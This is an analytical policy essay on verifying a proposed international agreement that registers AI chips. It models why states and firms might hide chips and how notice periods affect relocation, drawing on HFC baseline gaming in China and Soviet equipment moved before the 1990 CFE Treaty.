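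An agreement that monitors chips without capping them gives states little reason to hide or stockpile them. Under the modest agreement that Daley considers in War on the Rocks, states may still carry out the training runs they declare. Owners can use a declared chip for almost anything they could use a hidden one for, so d is close to v, and the main remaining benefit of hiding a chip is secrecy.

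Some owners could still gain a lot from concealment. Daley says such a bargain requires a belief that no small lead will last, and that the losses from an emergency race to catch up must exceed the gains from concealment. He also proposes that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else an inspector might learn, and that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. This would reduce the value of secrecy, though Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone could do it against a hostile state.

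### What happened when refrigerant makers knew the baseline years

The best-documented race to raise a baseline comes from the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate. In October 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs from a baseline under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. China's baseline is its average production and use in 2020–2022, plus 65 percent of the baseline for an older group of gases that HFCs were replacing. Producers therefore knew more than three years ahead which years would count. China had to freeze at the baseline in 2024 and must make a first cut of 10 percent by 2029.

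China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes refrigerant producers speeding up plant construction before the baseline years. In 2019 the industry added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, an HFC used in household air conditioners, and 90,000 tonnes of two other HFCs. Quotas on the previous generation of refrigerants had led to shortages and much higher prices, so producers had reason to expect the same from quotas on HFCs.

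The producers then cut prices to sell as much as they could. *配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑*, a January 2023 report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times based on interviews with the companies, put the price of R32, an HFC, at 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne, when it cost about 18,000 to make. Juhua, one of the largest producers, sold 46 percent more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32 percent lower, and its net profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. An executive at Yonghe said his company had stopped making R32 late in 2022 because its sales record would already earn about enough quota. A representative of a third producer, Sanmei, asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas.

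China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment states in its explanatory note to the draft 2024 quota plan, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, that producers kept HFCs in ample supply during the baseline years to raise their production quotas.

Selling at a loss during the three baseline years could be a sensible investment. Selling one extra tonne in each year raises the average by one tonne and, at a loss of about 5,000 yuan a tonne, costs 15,000 yuan in total. If the producer receives the whole extra tonne as quota, it can make that tonne in each of the five years from 2024 to 2028, and it breaks even if the profit is 3,000 yuan a tonne. Profit from any quota after 2028 would be additional.

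It is much harder to establish how far the race raised China's baseline. *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation* (Hu, 2024) puts the baseline at 1,852 million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent for production and 904 million for use. China used 769.4 million tonnes in 2023, or 85 percent of the baseline for use, according to figures from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported by Cooling Post. In *China's emissions of climate harming refrigerants*, the agency warns that the cap leaves room for emissions to grow. But the gap between use and the baseline does not measure how much the race inflated the baseline, because the formula adds the 65 percent allowance whatever producers do. The pandemic also held down demand in the baseline years, so nobody knows what normal sales would have been.

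Trends across developing countries are just as ambiguous. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note, reports that their combined production and consumption peaked in 2022 and then fell, well before they had to cut anything. The note calls this a significant achievement. But a race for quota would also have ended then, because 2022 was the last year that counted towards most of their baselines. The totals alone cannot show how much of the pattern each explanation accounts for.

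The Chinese government tried to restrain its companies. In December 2021 three agencies froze new production capacity for five common HFCs, two years before the amendment required a freeze, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. The companies already had far more capacity than they were using, so the freeze did not stop them from producing more in 2022. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment also withheld part of the 65 percent allowance from companies, partly to avoid a further glut. It sent outside auditors to check every producer's baseline data, but audits are designed to catch false figures, and these producers had actually made the gas.

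India's HFC baseline years are 2024 to 2026. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Restriction for production of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) while granting environmental clearance* (2026), an instruction to Indian permitting bodies, allows no new capacity after 31 December 2027. Later production permits will take account of the capacity operating on 1 January 2028. A plant that opens in 2027 is too late to raise the national baseline, but it could still win its owner a larger share of those permits. This gives companies an incentive to build early, but it isn't evidence that any company has inflated its figures.

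HFCs and chips are only partly comparable. An HFC producer had to sell gas below cost, while a company that buys chips early can use them in the meantime, so raising a chip baseline could be cheaper. But chip factories have limited output, and chips bought early would lose much of their value within a few years.

### Why states and firms would choose differently

Nearly every term in the formula has a different value for firms than for states. No company has yet had to declare AI chips to an international inspectorate, so the case for expecting most firms to comply rests on how businesses ordinarily work.

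Hidden chips are a poor commercial asset. A company with 100,000 of them has $3 billion tied up, and loses about $600 million of that every year if the chips last five years. It cannot openly rent them out to recover the money. A lender that financed the purchase will want repayment from revenue, and may want to inspect the chips if they secure the loan. Auditors compare the company's asset records with what it holds, and the technicians who run the site can report it. Any of these people could expose the company, which raises p, the probability of detection.

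Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal a hidden site. They also suggest adapting a nuclear practice in which inspectors visit a facility during construction to check that it has no hidden rooms.

Companies would also lose less by declaring. A cloud provider could keep selling access to its chips for permitted work, so d would be close to v. A company whose business is training frontier models would lose far more, because the draft would forbid that training. If the US government seized chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay compensation, as Scher and colleagues point out.

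A company's loss on discovery depends on national law. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to US companies, and amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. Until a country passes a similar law for chips, its prosecutors may have nothing to charge a company with. A company also cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. If a firm has $2 billion in assets, a $20 billion fine deters it no more than a $2 billion one, so it faces a limit of 50 percent instead of 11. The threat of prison for its directors would not be capped in this way.

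A company can also legally move its chips to a country outside the agreement before the rules take effect. It then has no violation to conceal, so p drops out of the calculation. But under the draft's presumption against sales to non-members, the exported chips would wear out without replacement. The move therefore suits an owner who wants to finish one large project quickly better than one who wants to run a business for decades.

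Governments have more ways to keep a secret. A state can classify a site, threaten its staff with prison, keep commercial auditors out and tell the police not to investigate. Article VII of the draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sites sensitive for national security. If a state is caught, its losses come mainly from abroad. Other members might impose sanctions, cut off its chip supply, leave the agreement or, as the draft's last resort, disable its AI facilities. A government that thinks its rivals depend too much on its trade to do any of this will estimate L as quite low.

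Verifiers should worry most about a company that hides chips on its government's orders. The government removes the threat of prosecution and may cover the cost of idle chips, while the company supplies the hardware and the engineers. The company's foreign lenders, suppliers and staff could still expose it, so this kind of hiding is easiest for companies with few of them.

### When each side hides because the other might

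A government that does not want to cheat may still hide chips as insurance against a rival that does. Baker argues in his study of nuclear inspection that when verification is weak, states are less afraid of being caught and have more reason to break the rules before the other side does, and violations are less likely to be stopped. He assumes that governments will recognise a weak system, because experts examine such systems closely.

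He also assumes that governments face either a prisoner's dilemma or a low-trust assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a low-trust assurance game, both sides would rather have full compliance, but neither wants to be the only one complying. This table shows illustrative payoffs to one government in an assurance game.

| | Rival declares everything | Rival hides chips |
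|---|---|---|
| Government declares everything | 4 | 0 |
| Government hides chips | 3 | 2 |

If the government is sure that its rival is honest, it declares everything and gets 4 instead of 3. Let q be the chance that the rival is hiding chips. Declaring yields 4(1 − q) on average and hiding yields 3(1 − q) + 2q, so hiding is better once q is above one third. The rival makes the same calculation. A government that trusts its rival's intentions may still expect it to hide chips out of fear, and so hide its own. Both then get 2 instead of 4. If hiding from an honest rival yielded 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which hiding is better at any value of q.

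The same fear raises v, the value of a hidden chip, in the payoff formula. Suppose a hidden chip is worth $300,000 to a government if its rival is also hiding chips, and $30,000 otherwise. If the government thinks there is a one in five chance that its rival is hiding chips, the expected value is $84,000. With a loss of $20 billion, the limit on p rises from 11 to 28 percent.

A secret stock of chips is poor insurance against a rival's cheating. It cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, and if the rival finds out, it has proof that its fears were justified. A few thousand hidden chips would also not be enough for a government to catch up with a rival secretly using hundreds of thousands, though they might be enough to run an existing dangerous model.

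Declared chips are usually better insurance than hidden ones. A government that found its rival cheating could leave the agreement and use its whole declared stock. START I worked partly in this way, since each side could keep up to 6,000 deployed warheads and a few dozen hidden ones would have changed little. The draft by Scher and colleagues would offer similar insurance. The United States and China would also each gather their own evidence about the other, which should lower q if their intelligence services are good enough.

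Other parts of the draft weaken this insurance. The draft concentrates chips in declared facilities partly so that other states could disable them if a party tried to race ahead, and it allows remote controls that would let the Executive Council switch chips off. These powers would make open cheating more dangerous, but they would also make a government less sure that it could use its declared chips if the agreement collapsed. That would give it more reason to keep some chips that nobody else could switch off.

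## The Soviet equipment moved before the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe

In 1989 and 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated limits on non-nuclear weapons in Europe that could have required the Soviet army to destroy much of its equipment. Before the governments signed, the army moved more than 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces out of the area the treaty would cover. It also reassigned several thousand more to forces that Soviet diplomats then described as exempt. The case is only an analogy for AI chips, but it involved both relocation and relabelling, and officials on both sides published detailed figures.

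### What the treaty counted

Sixteen NATO states and six Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, in Paris on 19 November 1990. Its limits applied only from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, so Soviet tanks in Siberia did not count. Inside that zone, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

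The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), a report to the US Senate before it voted on ratification, explains how these ceilings became obligations. Each alliance divided its total among its members, and the Soviet Union received 13,150 of the Warsaw Pact's 20,000 tanks. Every state then had to eliminate its excess:

items to eliminate = items in the zone at signature − items the state may keep

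If a state held more equipment when the treaty entered into force than when it signed, its required reductions were calculated from the larger figure. It had 40 months to cut up, blow up or smash the excess, or to convert a limited number of vehicles to civilian use. Each tank moved east of the Urals before signing left one fewer to scrap, but once a state had signed, it could not simply send its excess out of Europe.

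The baseline declaration came on 18 November, the day before the signing. Delegates exchanged books of military data in Vienna's Hofburg Palace, according to a history of the treaty's inspections hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group. Within days, US officials told President George H. W. Bush that the discrepancy in the Soviet data came to between 20,000 and 40,000 items.

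### The move beyond the Urals

They could see a discrepancy because the Soviet Union had earlier supplied figures for July 1988. The main part of the Senate committee's report compares the two sets of figures. The November column below includes Moscow's February 1991 corrections and the reassigned equipment.

| | In the zone, July 1988 | Moved east before signature | Of those, stored or kept for repairs | In the zone, November 1990 | Soviet limit |
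|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 16,400 | 8,400 | 21,658 | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 15,900 | 4,700 | 31,615 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 25,000 | 23,400 | 15,018 | 13,175 |
| Total | 141,780 | 57,300 | 36,500 | 68,291 | 46,325 |

The Soviet total fell by 73,489 items, and the move east accounts for 57,300 of them. For the rest, Moscow said it had destroyed or exported 10,900 items and converted 8,900 MT-LB troop carriers into a version that the treaty did not limit. Mechanics converted them by removing the seats from one side and welding in ammunition racks. Those two figures total about 3,600 more than the rest of the drop. They may cover a different period, and the army was probably still receiving new equipment.

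US officials once told the committee that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the final obligation was about 23,000. *The CFE Treaty* (Lowenthal, 1992), a Congressional Research Service briefing, puts the obligation at 74,000 in January 1990 and 18,840 after the transfers. The lower figure appears to leave out the later settlement over reassigned equipment. If the January figure was up to date, most of the transferred equipment left the zone in the last eleven months of the talks. Richard Kerr, the acting director of the CIA, compared the withdrawal to the Oklahoma land rush.

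### Why the army moved it

Soviet diplomats in Vienna said the army had withdrawn thousands of weapons in 1989 and 1990 because Mikhail Gorbachev had announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988 and the new governments of Eastern Europe wanted Soviet troops to leave. Some of the weapons had gone to divisions in Asia and others to depots. The diplomats added that nobody should have been surprised, since the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference in early October, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had sent Washington a list on 13 October.

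Some of this was true. A US intelligence briefing in the online archive of the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media found that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe matched Gorbachev's promise, with about half of the equipment and units gone about halfway through. But on 3 October Shevardnadze had told reporters to expect about 76,000 ground weapons in the zone at the end of the year, roughly 8,000 more than the final count.

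The Senate committee listed three causes: the unilateral cuts, the agreements with Eastern European governments, and the Soviet defence establishment's wish to avoid destroying its equipment. It did not estimate how much each contributed. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) says that 70 percent of the armoured vehicles went to units in the east, which could use them to replace older ones, but only 6 percent of the artillery did. The Soviet army probably had little need for the 23,400 guns it stored beyond the Urals, so avoiding destruction is a more plausible motive for moving the artillery than for moving the vehicles. Soviet officials gave other reasons, including a shortage of storage west of the Urals and too few places to scrap weapons on the treaty's timetable.

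The army also maintained the equipment badly. US officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed*) that satellite images showed tanks standing in the open in Siberia, and that restoring them would take two years or more. Whatever the generals intended, tanks in that condition were a poor reserve for a sudden return to Europe.

### Fewer places to inspect

Inspectors could visit a declared "object of verification", usually a military unit that held some of the weapons limited by the treaty. In October the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other negotiators informally that his country would have 1,600 of these objects when the treaty was signed. After the equipment moved east, the number fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. Soviet diplomats said this was because many specialised units no longer had any limited weapons.

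The number of inspections a state had to accept depended on its number of objects. In the opening phase the quota was 20 percent of those objects, so the 900 or so that the Soviet Union declared meant about 180 inspections, while 1,500 would have meant 300. The committee still considered 180 ample, citing experts who calculated that about 11 inspections would give 90 percent confidence of detecting a 20 percent excess at declared sites. But it warned that states could manipulate this kind of quota. A government can reduce its number of units by reorganising them, whereas it would have to remove weapons to lower a quota based on weapons.

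Some doubted that all the missing objects had gone for legitimate reasons. According to Lowenthal, President Bush reported to Congress in December 1991 that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty by failing to declare all of them.

### The reassigned weapons

The declaration also revealed that the Soviet High Command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry, the Soviet marines, and created a coastal defence force with its own tanks and artillery. The High Command had also assigned armoured troop carriers to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's land-based nuclear missiles. All of this equipment had stayed in Europe, and the Soviet Union did not deny having it, but Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not limit it.

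| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

These are the Senate committee's figures, except that its report misprints the total for armoured vehicles as 3,462. The Federation of American Scientists history gives the rocket forces 1,791 vehicles, which would make the total 5,547. This is apparently a misprint, because the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) also has 1,701. A later chapter of the history, *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, puts the reassigned equipment at 6,289 items. The likely reason is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article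 Analysis of the Statements*, a US commentary on the eventual settlement. At signature the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items, including some belonging to internal security troops and to DOSAAF, a civilian organisation that gave military training. In February 1991 it accepted that all the DOSAAF items, and the security troops' tanks and artillery, counted. Almost 5,500 items remained in dispute.

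The Soviet Union broke no obligation by moving equipment east, because the treaty had not been signed when the trains left. Other countries had done the same on a smaller scale. The United States had sent 700 tanks from Europe to Egypt and sold about 200 to Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. It promised, however, to count the tanks it shipped to its own forces in the Gulf towards the total it would destroy. NATO had considered proposing a freeze on weapons when the talks began. According to the Los Angeles Times, it dropped the idea because a freeze would have kept Soviet troops in Eastern Europe while pressure was growing there for them to leave, and because some members wanted to sell or give away their own older weapons. Days before the signing, the United States proposed moving the baseline back to September to include several thousand more Soviet weapons, but the signed treaty used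 the date of signature.

The reassignments were different because they conflicted with the text Soviet leaders had just signed. Article III counted every weapon of a limited type inside the zone unless it fell under a listed exception, such as weapons awaiting export, museum pieces or the troop carriers of internal security forces, and no exception covered naval units. Soviet diplomats replied that naval forces had always been outside the negotiations. The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected this. *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that US officials disagreed about the motive. Pentagon officials tended to see "plain old chiseling", while others thought the generals wanted to bring navies into the next round of talks, or to keep weapons after losing their Eastern European buffer.

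Soviet allies also used the exceptions. A state had fewer weapons to destroy if it could class more of them as exports. Czechoslovakia had declared 11,304 weapons in November, and after the signing it raised the number it intended to export to about 5,560. Bulgaria listed some 1,326. The treaty exempted only exports consistent with a state's normal practice, and the United States and others questioned both plans.

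### Weapons nobody could account for

A smaller number of weapons appeared neither in the declaration nor on the list of reassigned equipment. US intelligence agencies were fairly confident that the Soviet Union had failed to declare about 800 ground weapons still in the zone. Another 3,000 or so arrived east of the Urals after 19 November and may have been west of them that day. Soviet officials agreed that about 800 disputed aircraft had been in the zone, but argued that they were too old to meet the treaty's definition. Some observers thought as many as 18,000 extra weapons had been in the zone at signature, but the committee concluded that nobody would ever be able to confirm that figure.

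Agencies had struggled to follow the movements that autumn, because much of the equipment came from covered storage or from units the army was disbanding. Kerr's best explanation for the errors was that the Soviet figures in the baseline declaration described what the army intended to have in the zone when the treaty entered into force.

When the committee approved the treaty, it added a condition that the United States would seek additional destruction if the president found that any state had held more equipment at signature than it declared. Additional views attached to the report argued for a stricter rule that would bar the use of false figures in calculating the Soviet Union's required reductions.

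### The settlement and its twelve-year tail

The Bush administration refused to send the treaty to the Senate until Moscow gave way on the reassigned weapons, and other signatories also held up ratification. The Soviet Union had reason to settle because it was already withdrawing from Eastern Europe, and US officials believed it needed the next agreement, on troop numbers, more than NATO did. After six months of talks, Soviet diplomats presented two statements in Vienna on 14 June 1991.

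One statement was legally binding and covered the reassigned equipment. The naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to cut an equal number, 3,738 items, elsewhere. It could move about half of these out of the zone if it eliminated the same number beyond the Urals. Another 753 vehicles only had to go through the MT-LB conversion. The rocket forces' 1,701 troop carriers stayed outside the limits under the exception for internal security. In future, all land-based weapons of a type limited by the treaty would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty or the statement specified otherwise.

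Moscow never had to withdraw its reading of Article III. Senators Joe Biden, Claiborne Pell and Jesse Helms had wanted to make ratification conditional on the correct reading, and the committee later wrote that the Soviet Union would probably have accepted that condition as a fait accompli. But the settlement recovered most of the disputed weapons without requiring anyone to prove or admit bad faith.

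In the other statement, a political commitment with less legal force, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces by the end of 1995. This total of 14,500 was about a quarter of the equipment it had moved east. It also promised not to store the rest in sets ready for military units. Foreign inspectors had no right to visit, so the Soviet Union undertook to leave enough visible evidence for other countries to check by satellite.

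The US Senate approved the treaty by 90 votes to 4 in November 1991, and it entered into force in July 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia took over the pledge and missed the deadline. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organisation, it had eliminated 1,264 tanks, 685 armoured vehicles and 3,453 artillery systems by the end of 1995, or 37 percent of the total. Russian officials blamed the cost. In 1996 the treaty's members accepted a new deadline of 2000, and later let Russia temporarily substitute up to 2,300 armoured vehicles for tanks. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia announced in June 2003 that it had finished destroying the tanks, and that the United States and its NATO allies confirmed this.

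### What carries over to chips

The zone covered by the CFE treaty ended inside Soviet territory, so the army could move a tank out of the count and still command it. A worldwide count of chips would have no such boundary. An agreement among only some states would have one at the border of every state that stayed out, but an owner who moved chips across it would depend on a foreign government's goodwill. The chips would still lose less of their usefulness than the tanks did, because an engineer can use a processor in another country over a network, while a tank in Siberia is far from any war in Europe.

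Article III was strong because it covered every weapon of a given type and then listed the exceptions, so 21 governments could point to the same sentence when the Soviet Union invented a new exception. The rocket forces' vehicles went uncounted under an exception that already existed. These cases suggest that a rule for chips based on computing capacity would be as strong, but that any exemption for military sites, exports or broken hardware would need a limit on how much a party could put into it.

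The search for missing Soviet weapons is a discouraging precedent. US agencies were looking for large vehicles, had watched the Soviet army by satellite for years, and could compare the declaration with Soviet figures from July 1988. Estimates of undeclared ground weapons still ranged from 800 to 18,000, or 1 to 26 percent of the Soviet total at signature. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot count the chips inside them, and no government has yet supplied comparable earlier figures for chips. Verifiers could at least check many chip purchases against foreign manufacturers' sales records, whereas the Soviet army got its tanks from Soviet factories.

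The Soviet government owned all the equipment, so it could order the move, answer for it and promise to scrap 14,500 weapons. Most AI chips belong to companies, so a secret move would be harder to coordinate. An inaccurate declaration could also be harder to correct, because the government might first need a law to make the companies cooperate.

Delay would also matter more with AI chips. Russia finished scrapping the tanks twelve years after the Soviet pledge, and NATO could wait because the tanks were rusting in the open. A party that took as long to give up its undeclared chips could use them for their entire working life first.

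## How the length of notice changes what can be moved

The Soviet army moved its weapons during about twenty months of negotiation, before any treaty deadline began to run. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave a similar gap, since owners could start moving chips as soon as a declaration looked likely, long before the 120-day period began.

### When the clock starts

Suppose, for illustration, that governments negotiate for 180 days and take another 180 to ratify. An owner who began preparing at the first meeting would have 480 days before the register was due, only 120 of which would come from the deadline written into the treaty.

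Few owners would act on a first meeting, because hiding chips costs money and the agreement might never arrive. Adding that doubt to the earlier calculation of when hiding pays gives a rough starting point for each kind of owner. Let a be the chance that the agreement takes effect. The owner pays the cost of hiding (c per chip) now and gains only if the agreement arrives, so early hiding pays when

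a × [(1 − p)v − pL ÷ N] > c

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that there are 100,000 chips (N), declared chips are seized and the penalty (L) is $20 billion, and that the chance of discovery (p) is 5 percent. For a commercial owner whose chips are worth $30,000 each, the bracket, which is the expected gain from hiding a chip if there is an agreement, comes to $18,500. Hiding a chip costs $5,000, so it pays once the chance of an agreement passes 27 percent. For a government that values each chip at $300,000, the bracket is $275,000 and hiding pays once the chance passes 2 percent. The government could therefore start hiding chips years before the company. A company that expected to keep using its declared chips, at a value of $20,000 each, would have no reason to hide any.

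Firms act on expected restrictions before they are announced. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity outside China because they feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to restrict such rentals. The US Commerce Department announced a restriction on 16 November.

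Drafts also leak. In March 2026 Reuters saw a document in which US officials considered requiring a licence even for some installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported that the Commerce Department then confirmed it was debating new rules. A treaty text that passed between several governments would be harder to keep secret.

### A simple model of notice

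The number of chips that an owner, or a whole country, could move before the baseline date depends on three things:

chips moved = daily rate × (days of notice − set-up delay)

If the notice is shorter than the delay, nothing moves. Suppose, again for illustration, that the rate is 1,000 chips a day and the delay is 30 days. Forty days of notice would then allow 10,000 chips to move, and 150 days would allow 120,000, which is twelve times as many chips for less than four times the notice. The 480 days in the earlier example would allow 450,000.

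The constant rate is the weakest assumption. People who are new to a task usually start slowly. If the rate began at zero after the delay and rose by 10 chips a day until it reached 1,000, a government could move only 500 chips with 40 days of notice and 70,000 with 150 days. Short notice would then limit relocation more than the simple formula suggests. But a government that had made its plans during the talks could move most of its chips in the first few days, and short notice would achieve much less.

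The 30-day delay is nearly as doubtful, because it depends on what the owner wants to do with the chips. Storing them takes little preparation, but running them takes a building with power and cooling, and 120,000 H100-equivalents would need about 120 megawatts. An owner without spare data centres could not use that many within 150 days, so many of the moved chips would sit idle. The formula also doesn't cap the total at the number of chips the owner has.

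Verifiers may find it easier to slow the movement of chips than to shorten the notice. At 150 days, halving the rate from 1,000 to 500 chips a day prevents 60,000 chips from moving, the same number as shortening the notice by 60 days. Scher and colleagues suggest several measures that would slow movement. Authorities would track domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement began. On day 1, national and international staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone taking chips out, and aircraft would watch for suspicious activity.

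### How fast smugglers have moved chips

The best available check on the daily rate is the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China, where the United States has restricted their sale since October 2022. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, without naming its author. The estimate is very probably from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a central figure of 466,000 chips. The two other main public estimates do not fit, because one covers only 2024 and the other is 378,000 chips.

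Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It took the number of chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported leaving legitimate supply chains and scaled it up to account for undetected schemes, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of vendors inside China by the volume each probably handled, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

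The range is wide because both methods depend on how much diversion has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25 percent. The reported cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. In the other, according to press reports, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had far fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court.

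The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). Sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, though the think tank calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Dividing Epoch AI's yearly estimates by the number of days gives average rates.

| Year | Chips smuggled (90% range) | Chips per day | H100-equivalents smuggled (90% range) | H100-equivalents per day |
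|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 460 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 430 |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 770 | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 1,300 |

Smuggling into China in 2025 therefore totaled about 1,000 chips a day. A single scheme is slower. According to the Supermicro indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China between April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's entry for the case, that is about 16,000 chips, or about 270 a day if the shipments took two full months.

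The events of that spring also suggest that 30 days' notice gives people with an existing supply network too much time. In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By May, according to DigiTimes, vendors in China were openly advertising racks of the much faster B200 on social media at about 50 percent above the standard price. The sellers had been building their supply networks since earlier controls, so they had little left to set up.

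A government moving its own chips within its borders could go much faster than smugglers, who have to get past foreign customs officers and prosecutors. The Soviet army moved an average of about 170 heavy weapons a day between January and November 1990, if the US estimates of its treaty obligations are right, and a tank is far harder to move than a server.

Shorter notice would not affect chips that smugglers had already moved. In the model, cutting notice from 150 days to 40 keeps 110,000 chips in place, which is about a quarter of the number that smugglers had probably moved to China by the end of 2025 (466,000). Beijing may be able to find the smuggled chips, since selling them is legal in China and the government could order their owners to declare them. If it chose not to, the manufacturers' sales records would show the chips in some other country.

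### Short notice and its costs

The model supports short notice. Each day cut from a notice period longer than the set-up delay keeps another day's worth of chips where inspectors can find them, and notice shorter than the delay leaves no time to move any. Short notice is also feasible for the largest sites, which governments could probably locate in days or weeks. The objections to it concern the other work the parties would have to do in that time.

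A hurried register would contain more mistakes. A company that has bought servers for years through several subsidiaries may not have a list of every chip it owns. Inspectors who find 3,000 unlisted chips cannot easily tell whether the company left them out by mistake or on purpose. The Soviet Union was still correcting its November 1990 figures in February 1991, even though those figures covered equipment owned by a single government.

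Surprise is harder to achieve with a treaty because the states it binds must agree to it. Washington can restrict exports without warning the companies that must obey, whereas the governments negotiating a treaty know its deadline before anyone else does. Short notice would surprise companies and the states that had no part in the drafting, but the two governments most able to run a secret project would have had months to prepare. Keeping the text from companies would also mean keeping it from the legislatures that must approve it.

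After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took 18 months to pass the law that applied it to US companies. A similar delay for chips would exceed the draft's 120 days by more than a year. During that time the government might have no power to make private owners report anything, or no procedure for compensating owners whose property it took.

Scher and colleagues expect consolidating the chips to take longer than finding them, because the receiving facilities may need more capacity. They propose that governments prepare these facilities in advance, install cameras and devices that limit data traffic, and train staff. They also want AI companies that know about the coming agreement to install security measures early. These are sensible ways to shorten the period after entry into force, but owners would learn from each one that a declaration was coming. A government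 that prepared thoroughly for a 10-day deadline would give its companies several months of informal notice.

Most of these objections apply more to moving and securing chips than to reporting them. A company can send in a rough count within days and correct it later, while building a new hall with enough power takes much longer. An agreement could therefore set an early deadline for the count and a later one for consolidation, whereas Article V of the draft allows 120 days for both.

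### Deadlines in stages

Scher and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the deadline depends on the size of the site. In their example, owners of data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days to declare and centralise their chips. Those with more than 10,000 would have the next 30 days, and smaller sites would follow. This order would let inspectors start with the easiest sites to find while intelligence services improved their search for the rest.

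They also warn that stages might give states more opportunities to hide chips and establish secret data centres. In the model, if the clock started at entry into force, the 10-day deadline would fall before the set-up delay ended, so no chips would leave the largest sites. Owners in the next group would have 40 days and could move 10,000 chips. Owners in later groups would have even longer, and their clusters are the hardest to see by satellite. A state could also break up a large site before entry into force to qualify for a later deadline.

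The choice between one deadline and several matters less if notice is counted, more realistically, from the start of negotiations. Negotiation and ratification take 360 days, so the three deadlines fall on days 370, 400 and 480. In the model, 340,000, 370,000 and 450,000 chips can be moved by those dates. Making every owner declare on day 370 would prevent some of the later movement, but most of the movement would already have happened.

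Another proposal in the paper by Scher and colleagues would reduce the disadvantage of stages by separating reporting from monitoring. Owners of covered clusters of any size would have to report them to their own government from day 1, while monitoring would proceed in stages, from the largest sites on day 1 to the smallest in the second year. An owner of 500 chips would then have no period in which it could lawfully leave them unreported, even though inspectors might not visit for months. This does little if the government itself is hiding chips, because the reports would still go to it first.

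### What buyers did before export controls

US export controls on chips are the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of notice, because the US government has imposed them repeatedly with different amounts of warning. They differ from a declaration because a buyer who expects a ban wants to acquire chips and has no need to hide them.

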